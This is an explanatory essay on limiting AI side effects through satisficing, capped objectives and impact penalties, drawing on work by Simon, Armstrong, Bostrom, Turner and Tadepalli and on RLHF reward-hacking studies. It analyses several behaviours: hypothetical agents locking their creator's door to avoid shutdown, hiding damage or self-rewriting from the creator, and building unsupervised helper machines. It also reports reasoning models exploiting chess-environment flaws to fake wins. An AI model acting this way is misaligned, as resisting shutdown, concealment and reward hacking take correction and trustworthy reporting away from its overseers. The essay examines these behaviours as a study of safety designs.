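# Satisficing, bounded objectives and creator approval as limits on an AI's side effects

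## Objectives, maximisers and side effects

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach an objective. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require and its designers did not want. Side effects arise because people cannot write down everything they care about. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes, for example, may damage furniture that is in its way. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit side effects without a complete list of what matters. These include objectives that require a good enough result instead of the best one, penalties for changing the world, and objectives that take into account the approval of the agent's creator. All of these depart from a standard model of choice in which the agent maximises expected utility.

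### Maximising expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The number need not track money or pleasure, and the preferences need not be selfish. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will bring about, it also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected utility: the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an option A,

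EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in the sun. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three utilities are changed from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. Whoever writes a utility function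 therefore has to get the proportions right as well as the ranking.

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, describes this as still the prevailing account of what it is to pursue one's ends rationally. Textbooks also describe much of machine learning as producing agents that maximise a reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) objects that no real training run produces such an agent, because the model is finite, the data are a sample, and the search for the best settings stops early, so some error always remains. The maximiser is therefore an idealisation, and arguments about it apply to real systems only to the extent that those systems come close to it.

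### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an example that later papers have repeatedly reused. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the robot's path. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

The agent can break the vase without malfunctioning. Its utility function must give every outcome a number and cannot leave any outcome unspecified. If the designer writes a function of the box's position alone, a room with the box moved and the vase whole gets the same number as a room with the box moved and the vase in pieces, so the vase is worth nothing to the agent. Amodei and colleagues describe this as an implicit expression of indifference, and they point out that an indifferent agent may badly disrupt its surroundings for a tiny advantage in the task.

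In a smaller example, with invented numbers, an agent must make ten paperclips by evening. The wire is at the far end of a workshop, and a vase stands in the way. The agent's creator, whose approval it is meant to keep, is in the next room, free to walk in, answer a question or switch the agent off. The designers have given the agent a utility of 1 if ten clips are ready by evening and 0 if they are not. This utility is the proxy, the objective the agent actually has, as distinct from what its designers want. They also want the vase whole and the creator able to come and go. On the same scale, a broken vase reduces the outcome's value to the designers by 0.5, and a creator locked in the next room reduces it by 1.

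| Plan | Expected utility by the proxy | Expected utility by the designers' own values |
|---|---|---|
| Start late | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Walk round the vase | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Go straight through the vase | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Go through the vase and lock the creator's door against interruptions | 0.995 | −0.505 |

An AI that maximises the proxy chooses the last plan because it can always become a little more certain that it has made ten clips, even though an eleventh would add nothing to its score.

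A very small correction would change the agent's choice between the second plan and the third. Any penalty above 0.01 for breaking the vase, a fiftieth of what the vase is worth to the designers, would make the agent go round it. So it is harder for the designers to think of the vase at all than to set the right penalty. As Amodei and colleagues note, there are many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot might short or a wall it might damage, and it may not be feasible to name and penalise each one. They also suggest that unplanned changes will be bad on average, because the present state of a room tends to reflect what somebody wanted. An unplanned change can still improve a room, and the robot need not avoid one that does.

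Household robots have caused many side effects that their objectives did not cover. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after deployment in Asia. According to the paper, designers struggle with such effects for three reasons: side effects are hard to foresee at all, systems meet conditions that their tests did not contain, and users differ in what they mind.

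The same survey sorts side effects by seven properties, including how severe they are, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether the agent could have avoided them. Breaking the vase is irreversible and avoidable, and does not stop the agent from finishing its task. Side effects that do not interfere with the task are hard to catch at the design stage, because the agent still does well by the measure in use. Detecting the damage does not solve this, because a robot may register a scratch it has left on a wall without having any information that people dislike scratches.

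Not every side effect comes from the objective, though. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood on the street and would not move. The objective was fine, but the cars' programming lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which engineers later added. A different utility function would not have helped, so remedies that change the objective address only some of the side effects Saisubramanian and colleagues describe.

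*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gave researchers a way to measure some of the gap between proxy and intention. In one of its small simulated worlds, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal square, and a box is in the way. Pushing the box down gives a shorter route but leaves the box where the agent cannot push it back. Pushing it to the right takes longer but can be undone. Like the paperclip proxy, the reward leaves out the side effect, in this case the box's final position. A separate performance score takes the reward and subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent can therefore earn a high reward and a low performance score.

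### Goodhart's law

In the table of plans, the proxy score and the score on the designers' values both rise by 0.58 from the first row to the second. From the second row to the last, the proxy score rises by another 0.015, while the score on the designers' values falls by 1.485. Weak selection on the proxy does good because poor plans are poor by both standards. Plans that already score near the top on the proxy differ largely in what it leaves out.

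Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in writing about monetary policy. It is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A more specific version is useful for AI, which is that optimising hard for a proxy selects the cases where the proxy differs from the intended goal.

How bad this gets depends on the statistics of the error. Maier and colleagues set out the current mathematics, which comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi. If M is the proxy and G is the true goal, the error is ξ = M − G. Selection keeps only the top fraction α of a large population of candidates, ranked by M, and becomes stricter as α shrinks. The paper's candidates are trained models, but the same description fits a list of plans. The effect of stricter selection on G among the selected candidates depends mainly on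 the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. If extremely good candidates are more common than extremely large errors, a high M usually indicates a high G and further selection still helps. As large errors become relatively more common, the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates falls towards zero and further selection is useless. With even heavier-tailed errors, the correlation becomes negative and stricter selection lowers the average G, in some cases without limit.

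The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and the discrepancy can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves free. They add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since nobody can write G down. The second claim looks firmer than the first. If nobody can write G down, nobody can know the tails of the error either, which is reason to doubt a confident forecast of harm about as much as a confident reassurance. This uncertainty does support a safety margin, and the paper's practical conclusion is a limit on how far developers push optimisation.

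Recent systems already go beyond their tasks in ways that fit the pattern. In tests published in 2025 and cited by Maier and colleagues, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea of settling for enough described how people choose before it was applied to AI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who surveys his options and calculates the best, with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before he sees the next,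 so he takes the first offer of at least $15,000. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but he may never have both offers at once.

Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each side. In the two games he examined, Simon looked only for a clearly winning position instead of ranking all the positions, and he needed fewer than 100 lines of play.

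In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his interest in decision-making to a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. Two officials there could not agree how to divide money between maintaining playgrounds and supervising the children on them. Economics textbooks recommended balancing the marginal return on one against the other, but the officials could not do this because nobody had a measure of either return. Simon proposed that people in that position form an aspiration about how good an option they should find, search until they find one that meets it, and then stop. He called this satisficing. It requires only a reasonable amount of calculation and can work with very incomplete information.

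AI safety researchers use "satisficing" for nearly the opposite situation. Simon's seller stops because further search is expensive or beyond him. The AI may be able to find the best option with almost no effort, but its behaviour is deliberately limited so that it stops short, because the option that scores best by the proxy is suspect.

Parts of Simon's theory fit this new purpose badly. A threshold meant as a safeguard has to stay where the designers put it, but Simon's aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A very capable agent finds good options easily, so its aspiration level would keep rising. Simon allows that, in long-run equilibrium, such an agent might behave just like an optimiser that accounts for search costs. He also counted finding the optimum of a simplified world as a form of satisficing. By that definition, the agent that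 goes through the vase is already a satisficer, because it has found the best plan for a world that contains only paperclips.

There are three kinds of remedy for an AI's side effects. The first is to bound the objective. A satisficer, in the AI safety sense, is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. The second is an impact penalty, which subtracts a term from the objective in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, so that a broken vase counts against a plan even if nobody listed vases. The third is to add a term for the creator's approval. If a broken vase would upset the creator, the agent has a reason to walk around the vase or ask first, but it may also have a reason to hide the damage if the vase breaks.

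## What "enough" can mean

An instruction to make enough paperclips can mean several different decision rules, at least three of which people call "satisficing". Suppose utility equals the number of clips and the target is nine.

- A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected number of clips is at least nine. Its test is E[U] ≥ 9.
- A capped maximiser gives no value to clips beyond the ninth. It chooses the plan with the highest E[min(U, 9)], where min(U, 9) is the smaller of U and 9.
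- A first-acceptable search examines plans one at a time and takes the first that passes a test, such as E[U] ≥ 9. Simon's house seller followed a rule of this kind.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), applied the threshold to expected utility. His satisficer accepts a plan that leaves it 90% sure of having built ten clips, because the expected number of clips, 0.9 × 10 = 9, meets the threshold. It then has no reason to build more clips or keep counting the ones it has.

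A commenter on the post described a gamble that this agent and a capped maximiser would evaluate differently. The plan has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ clips and otherwise produces none. Its expected number of clips is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, so it passes the satisficer's test, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped maximiser values the plan at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 9 for nine certain clips.

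The satisficer averages over the outcomes and then compares the average with nine, so a huge payoff in one very unlikely outcome can make up for failure in all the others. The capped maximiser limits each outcome to nine before averaging, so a huge payoff can't make up for failure elsewhere. Its score, E[min(U, 9)], is never higher than E[U], and it reaches nine only if the plan is certain to produce at least nine clips.

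People confuse the two rules. Another commenter compared a guaranteed 20 clips with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none, and said that a satisficer would definitely prefer the 20. Someone replied that both options are above the threshold, so a satisficer is indifferent. The original commenter was describing a capped maximiser, for which the options are worth 9 and 8.1 respectively.

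A search that stops at the first acceptable plan will take the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble if that comes first on its list, without examining the plan for nine certain clips. The rules also differ when no plan is good enough. A capped maximiser takes the best plan available, a first-acceptable search may continue, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what it does.

### Why a cap does not make an agent modest

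The agent that locked its creator's door in the workshop was already a capped maximiser, because an eleventh clip was worth nothing to it.

The same thing happens if utility is the number of clips, capped at ten. Suppose plan A yields ten clips with probability 0.99 and none otherwise, so its expected utility is 9.9. Plan B adds guards around the workshop and endless recounting, which raise the probability to 0.9999 and the expected utility to 9.999. The capped maximiser chooses plan B. Once a plan aims at ten clips, the agent can improve its score only by making success more probable, and it will use whatever means it has to do so.

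In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that limiting a paperclip-making AI's goal to a specific number of clips, such as a million, would not give it a reason to stop there, unless the AI had a special kind of motivation or its goal penalised very wide effects on the world. A reasonable agent never gives exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting the clips again has a higher expected utility than halting. Bostrom called the possible result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns more and more resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 summary of his chapter by Katja Grace, applies the argument to an agent whose only goal is to make ten clips.

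The argument needs one more step, because counting does not create clips. Nor can a rational agent expect a recount to make it more confident on average, since the possible gain in confidence is balanced by the possible loss. Recounting is worthwhile only because the agent might find that a clip is missing and make another. An agent that could no longer make or repair clips would have no reason to recount, but most agents with a workshop could still do both.

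### Costs, deadlines and risky plans

One reply to Bostrom is that these gains are tiny, so even a small penalty for effort would outweigh them. Suppose that plan A's 0.01 chance of failure comes entirely from undetected faults, and that each recount fixes nine-tenths of those that remain. The first recount adds 0.09 clips to the expected total, the second adds 0.009 and the third adds 0.0009. If the designers subtract 0.001 from the agent's utility for each recount, the agent stops after two. Even a faster agent that loses only a thousandth as much utility per recount stops after five.

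The penalty for effort does much less to prevent the damage in the workshop, because effort is a poor measure of harm and a drastic action can take very little of it. Locking the door took a few seconds and raised the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.995, which is worth 0.05 clips on the ten-clip scale. To prevent it, the designers would have to set the penalty for those seconds above 0.05 clips, over fifty times the penalty that stopped the recounting. Penalizing effort also makes the agent more likely to break the vase, because going straight through is quicker than walking round.

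A deadline has similar limits. The workshop agent has to finish by evening, and nothing it does afterwards can change its score, so it has no reason to count clips all night. But it can still use any spare time before evening to make success more certain. The deadline also makes interruptions more harmful to its score, which gives the agent a reason to lock the door.

Another reply is that drastic plans are risky. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that an agent with a modest target might not try to take over the world, because that would provoke opposition and could end in its defeat. This is a good argument for a cap. A plan with a 1% chance of seizing enough factories to make a billion clips, and a 99% chance of producing nothing, is worth ten million clips on average to an uncapped maximiser but only 0.1 to an agent capped at ten. If the capped agent can already make its ten clips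 with probability 0.9999, it would prefer a drastic plan only if that plan were even more reliable.

A cap makes an agent safer by removing the appeal of long shots. It is less clear how well this protection would last as agents became more capable. A more capable agent could carry out drastic plans more reliably, but it would also have less to gain from them if it could do the simple job more reliably.

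### The satisficer's indifference

A satisficer with a target of nine doesn't need guards or recounting, because plan A is worth 9.9 without them. But plan B, which includes them, also meets the target, so the satisficer has no reason to avoid them.

In the workshop, a satisficer might accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.9. Starting late scores only 0.40, so it fails. Three plans pass: walking round the vase, going through it, and going through it and also locking the creator's door. The threshold does not distinguish between them, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

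| Rule for choosing among acceptable plans | Plan chosen | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of ten clips | Break the vase and lock the door | −0.505 |
| Shortest time | Break the vase | 0.49 |
| Equal chance for each plan | Any of the three | 0.32 on average |
| Closest to what a careful person would do | Walk round the vase | 0.98 |

A random choice is much better for the designers than the maximiser's choice, but still worse than starting late, which was worth 0.40 to them and which the threshold rejected. A stricter threshold can make matters worse. At 0.985, walking round the vase no longer passes, leaving only the two plans that break it.

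A maximiser can face ties too, but in the real world it will rarely find many plans with exactly the same expected utility, whereas a satisficer will face ties routinely. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. An agent that considers ordinary human plans first will walk round the vase, while one that starts with the most reliable plans will choose the locked-door plan.

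Another commenter suspected that encoding "safe" for a satisficer would be about as hard as writing a safe utility function. That seems right if the designers have to put the harmless plans first by hand, since they would need to know which plans were harmless. They could instead base the order on what people usually do. Quantilizers extend this idea by choosing actions at random from a trusted distribution.

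A threshold on expected utility also depends on what the agent believes. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that an agent required to keep its expected utility above the threshold could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it got there, because its estimate would never fall without new information.

Designers can also set thresholds for several things at once, such as nine clips and a tidy workshop. One commenter hoped that many such requirements would make it harder for an agent to neglect anything people care about. How much this helps depends on how plans are tested against the thresholds. Suppose a plan has two equally likely results. One is two units above the first target and one unit below the second, and the other is the reverse. On average the plan is half a unit above each target, so it passes both tests, yet it is certain to miss one of the targets. A stricter test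 averages the worse margin from each result, which gives this plan a score of −1, so it fails.

### Caps and thresholds in language models

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is a proxy for human preferences, its scores can keep rising while the responses get worse, a problem known as reward hacking.

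*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a direct counterpart of the capped maximiser by replacing the reward r with min(r, 5.0), so the language model gained nothing from scores above 5. With lower ceilings, the responses got lower scores from the reward model but did better when another language model compared them with responses from the model before this training.

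Fu and colleagues then tried a smoother limit, called Preference as Reward. It subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the model's response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, so the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, with this method and several others, and compared each result with the starting model on a standard set of prompts. After adjustment for length, the model trained with Preference as Reward won 70.8% of comparisons, while the one trained with the original, unlimited reward won 0.1%.

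One method clipped the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average, and the resulting model won 0% of comparisons. The ceiling could rise with the scores, like one of Simon's aspiration levels. That may explain part of the failure, but not all of it, because a method that rescaled rewards between their running minimum and maximum, which could also move, won 67%.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from weaker pressure on a flawed proxy. Limiting the reward also makes training easier for the critic, a second network that estimates future reward, because very large rewards destabilise it. The benefit was smaller with a training algorithm that has no critic. Preference as Reward did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right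 moment.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the small differences in score that a maximiser will pursue. The researchers asked a popular reward model to score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". It gave Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. Djokovic and Farah are equally correct answers, but training on these scores would teach a language model to prefer Djokovic.

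As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues group responses of similar quality and give every response in a group the same reward. They score each response four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is. They then group responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of one another, and rank the groups with whole numbers. They prove that suitable cut-offs can perfectly separate better responses from worse ones while treating equally good ones alike, provided the error in each score is less than half the gap between neighbouring levels of quality, a condition that real reward models may not meet.

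To test the method, they built reward models that mostly rewarded following instructions but also rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". When 20% of the training comparisons favoured hedging, a language model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and got worse at the task. Training on the grouped scores limited the hedging and preserved performance. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging, but failed badly at 20%.

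With four existing reward models, grouped scores did better than raw scores in 10 of 24 comparisons of instruction-following and mathematics, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. This evidence is limited because each comparison used only three training runs and some results varied greatly. In one of the 14, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after one run with grouped scores failed. All the experiments used the same base model and training algorithm.

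In the workshop, grouping might put the plans that score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 together. The agent would then have no incentive to break the vase for an extra 0.01, but also no reason to avoid breaking it. In language-model training, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which acts as a partial tie-breaker. Among responses with equal reward, the penalty favours those the starting model was more likely to write, so how safe this is depends on the starting model.

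Satisficing can also limit a trained model as it writes. SITAlign, a method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. To choose each word or part of a word, it takes the most probable candidates, samples possible continuations, and estimates how the finished response would score on each objective. It favours candidates that lead to helpful responses, and harmlessness affects the choice only when its expected score would otherwise fall below the threshold.

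SITAlign's harmlessness threshold came from a small experiment with Zephyr-7B, an open language model. On a harmlessness scale from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so aiming for the highest possible score may be unnecessary. In a later test, also judged by GPT-4, SITAlign beat the leading method for combining several objectives by 22.3% on helpfulness while meeting its harmlessness threshold.

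SITAlign's threshold applies to an average, so a large chance of harmless responses can offset a small chance of a very harmful one. Satisficers have a similar weakness. The 90% figure also describes Zephyr's ordinary responses. SITAlign selects for helpfulness among the responses that pass, so if some harmful responses score as especially helpful, the selected responses could be harmful more often than Zephyr's ordinary ones.

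### Keeping a quantity within a range

A cap makes extra paperclips worthless to the agent, while a target range penalizes them, much as too much food or heat harms an animal. Biologists call keeping such quantities steady "homeostasis". An agent with a target range has a reason to stop the paperclip machine at ten, but it still has a reason to make very sure that the number is ten.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can follow objectives of this kind over many steps. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, through ten trials of 100 steps each. In the simplest homeostasis test, the model chose how much to eat at each step while random events moved its internal level up or down. It earned one point per unit eaten. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference.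 The model saw all its earlier choices and their results.

Both models usually kept a single quantity close to its target. With two independent quantities, they often kept both near their targets at first, then let one grow far too large. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their target of 100 for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 above. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the amount until it added 325 at step 99. The level was then almost 11,000 above its target. That step earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the excess, so the model was not exploiting a loophole in the reward.

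Another test had no upper limit on either resource, but each extra unit was worth less than the one before, and the model lost points if the two totals drifted apart. It could collect ten units per step. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then collected only the first resource from step 11 onwards. It finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. An explicit hint that balance was beneficial improved performance, but both models still made similar mistakes.

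These trials show that a language model can have a bounded objective, describe it correctly in its early choices and still behave as if more were always better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected clear examples and did not report overall failure rates, so the trials do not establish how often this happens. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may also have contributed to the behaviour, because eating always earned some reward, even when the penalty was far larger.

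Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, or that they may copy patterns from their own earlier choices. Some of the evidence fits copying better. In a test about harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units over and over, which did not maximise anything. The runaway sequence of 15, 20, 25 also looks like the model was continuing a number pattern. If copying is the main cause, giving the model less of its own history might help more than rewriting its objective.

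## Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

An AI that can rewrite its own program, or build other AIs, may not keep the decision rule its designers gave it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument has four steps:

1. Let U be the quantity that the satisficer's threshold applies to, such as the number of clips. A maximiser of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U. A satisficer with the same abilities sometimes makes a different one.
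2. The presence of a maximiser therefore gives at least as much expected U as the presence of a satisficer: E[U | there is a maximiser of U] ≥ E[U | there is a satisficer of U].
3. So if the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the strategy.
4. The strategy may be complicated, while rewriting itself is simple for an agent that can already improve itself. Becoming a maximiser is then the easier way.

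Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very well-programmed rules prevent a satisficer from becoming a maximiser. His one exception to the second step was that other agents might penalise the AI for being a maximiser. A creator who switched off every maximiser he found would impose such a penalty, but he would also give the AI a reason to hide the change.

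### The game show

A commenter on the post made up a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine clips, and if she turns those down she gets ten.

Sally knows before the toss that she would accept the nine clips, because nine meets her target. If she stays a satisficer, she can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 clips, which is below her target. She rewrites herself as a maximiser because she would then hold out for ten, which raises her expected number to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 and meets the target.

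Her problem is that she applies the same target anew at each decision. To average nine before the toss, she needs ten clips from a win to make up for the eight from a loss. Once she has won, she ignores the loss she might have had and settles for nine. Choosing at random between nine and ten after a win would still bring her average only to 8.75.

Sally could also solve this without rewriting herself, by choosing a whole strategy before the toss instead of one move at a time, and planning to turn down the first prize. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans this way already behaves like a maximiser. In this game it does, but only because no strategy can average more than nine. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would be acceptable and, as another commenter pointed out, Sally could still use her original tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

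### Acceptable plans and chosen plans

Armstrong's first three steps show that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan, but so are many other plans. The satisficer will choose to become a maximiser only if it breaks ties in favour of the easiest plan and rewriting itself is the easiest. An agent with wire and pliers would probably find it easier to bend ten clips than to design a maximiser. The argument is more plausible for long, difficult projects, where working out every step might be harder than designing a maximiser.

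An agent whose plan is already above its threshold has no need to change. For example, the workshop satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 can get 0.98 by walking round the vase. When a commenter raised this point, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the agent's requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. But making the clips would satisfy the requirement too, so the agent has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one. The outcome again depends on the tie-breaking rule.

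The argument fails for a capped maximiser. A capped maximiser with a target of nine clips would not replace itself with an ordinary clip maximiser, which would give up nine certain clips for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹. Armstrong accepted this and treated the disagreement as one about words, because agents with a threshold on expected utility tend to become maximisers, while capped maximisers, like the agent that locked the workshop door, are maximisers from the start.

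### Helpers that do not stop

Designers might forbid a satisficer from changing its own program, but it could still build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it. One commenter thought this was the real problem. The helper may carry on without supervision after the satisficer reaches its threshold and stops. Another added that the helper need not be a maximiser, since a machine that made paperclips and copies of itself would be dangerous enough.

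In the workshop, a satisficer might build a machine that turns wire into clips and leave it running. If ten clips are ready by evening, nothing the machine does after that can change the satisficer's score. Adding a switch to stop the machine after ten clips would take the satisficer a little work and wouldn't raise its score.

This worry needs fewer assumptions than the argument about self-rewriting, because the satisficer only has to be indifferent to what its helper does later. It does not have to prefer maximisers or find them especially easy to build. A ban on helpers is also hard to write. Armstrong called it very tricky to program a rule against releasing or becoming a maximiser "or something similar", and the self-copying machine shows why the rule needs that last phrase.

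### Why satisficers tend to keep their options open

A satisficer may resist its creator even if it never rewrites itself or builds a helper. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended an earlier result about maximisers to satisficers. They use "power" to mean, roughly, being able to bring about many different outcomes. Their satisficer picks at random, with equal chances, from all the final outcomes it could bring about that reach its threshold.

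Suppose the creator comes at noon to switch off the workshop agent. If the agent lets him, the only possible final outcome is that it is off. If it locks the door, it can end the day with the clips in a box, on the bench or on a shelf. The four outcomes have utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 0 in some order, and the threshold is 5, so two of them are acceptable.

There are 24 ways to assign the four utilities to the four outcomes. In 12 of them, being switched off is acceptable, and the agent chooses it half the time. In the other 12, being switched off is unacceptable, so the agent always locks the door. Averaged over all 24, the agent locks the door three times in four. This average is the same for any threshold that at least one outcome reaches, because across the 24 assignments the agent is equally likely to choose each outcome, and three of the four require a locked door.

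The theorem counts relabellings instead of averaging over them. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, then, ignoring ties, at least n times as many relabellings make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller. With a threshold of 5, the agent is more likely to lock the door under 12 relabellings and equally likely to lock it or be switched off under the other 12. With a threshold of 7, only one outcome is acceptable, so 18 relabellings favour locking the door and 6 favour being switched off, a ratio of exactly three to one.

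Turner and Tadepalli prove the same bound for maximisers, for agents that minimise utility, and for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Under all these rules, changing the utilities can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. A satisficer's threshold therefore does not weaken the guaranteed tendency. An agent that took the same action whatever its utility function would not have the tendency.

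The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent chooses among final outcomes and can bring about the one it chooses. Choosing an outcome at random and pursuing it is very different from acting at random at every step, just as driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep-learning system called DQN explored too poorly to learn to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger learning algorithms to be easier to redirect, and so to have the tendency more strongly.

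The proof also assumes that swapping the smaller set of outcomes with any one of its copies leaves the overall set of available outcomes unchanged. Real choices will rarely have this symmetry. Finally, the theorem gives every relabelling equal weight, including those that no designer would choose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build misaligned AIs that seek power over the world.

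The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the equal weighting, among other things, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He examines other theorems in detail but lists this one among those with the problems he describes. He argues that what matters is how AIs will behave given the choices designers actually make. A count of all possible utility functions shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. In the workshop, they could make sure that being switched off was always acceptable, and the average over 24 relabellings would then be a poor guide to their agent's behaviour.

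This objection seems right for outcomes that designers have thought about, but it is less reassuring about side effects, which often happen because nobody thought of them. Still, overlooking an outcome is not the same as relabelling outcomes at random, so "three times in four" does not estimate how often a real satisficer would lock the door.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems prove less than people conclude from them. They concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas a catastrophe would require an AI to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This gap matters more for forecasting catastrophe than for limiting side effects, because a locked door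 is already a side effect even if the agent pursues no further power.

He also objects that some of the modelled threats may have simple technical fixes, that the agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but have an implausibly simple psychology, and that they lack moral understanding or motivation. AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. But a satisficer that chose only by its threshold would not act on such judgements, however well it understood them, unless its designers built them into its utility function or its tie-breaking rule. Real AIs may not be such simple satisficers, in which case the theorem does not describe them.

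### Limited satisficers and two-sided targets

Armstrong's response to these problems was to write down the behaviour he wanted instead of hoping that a threshold would produce it. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, began from the informal idea of an agent that pursues its goal with little effort and little disturbance, and gives up if it can't succeed without a great deal of disturbance. He proposed that a satisficer for U should have these properties, among others:

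- It would not be much help to a maximiser of U.
- It would not put up much resistance to an agent that minimises U.
- It would not have large effects on the world for the sake of small gains in U.
- Its existence would make little difference to agents with other goals, and they would gain little by trading with it or changing its goal.

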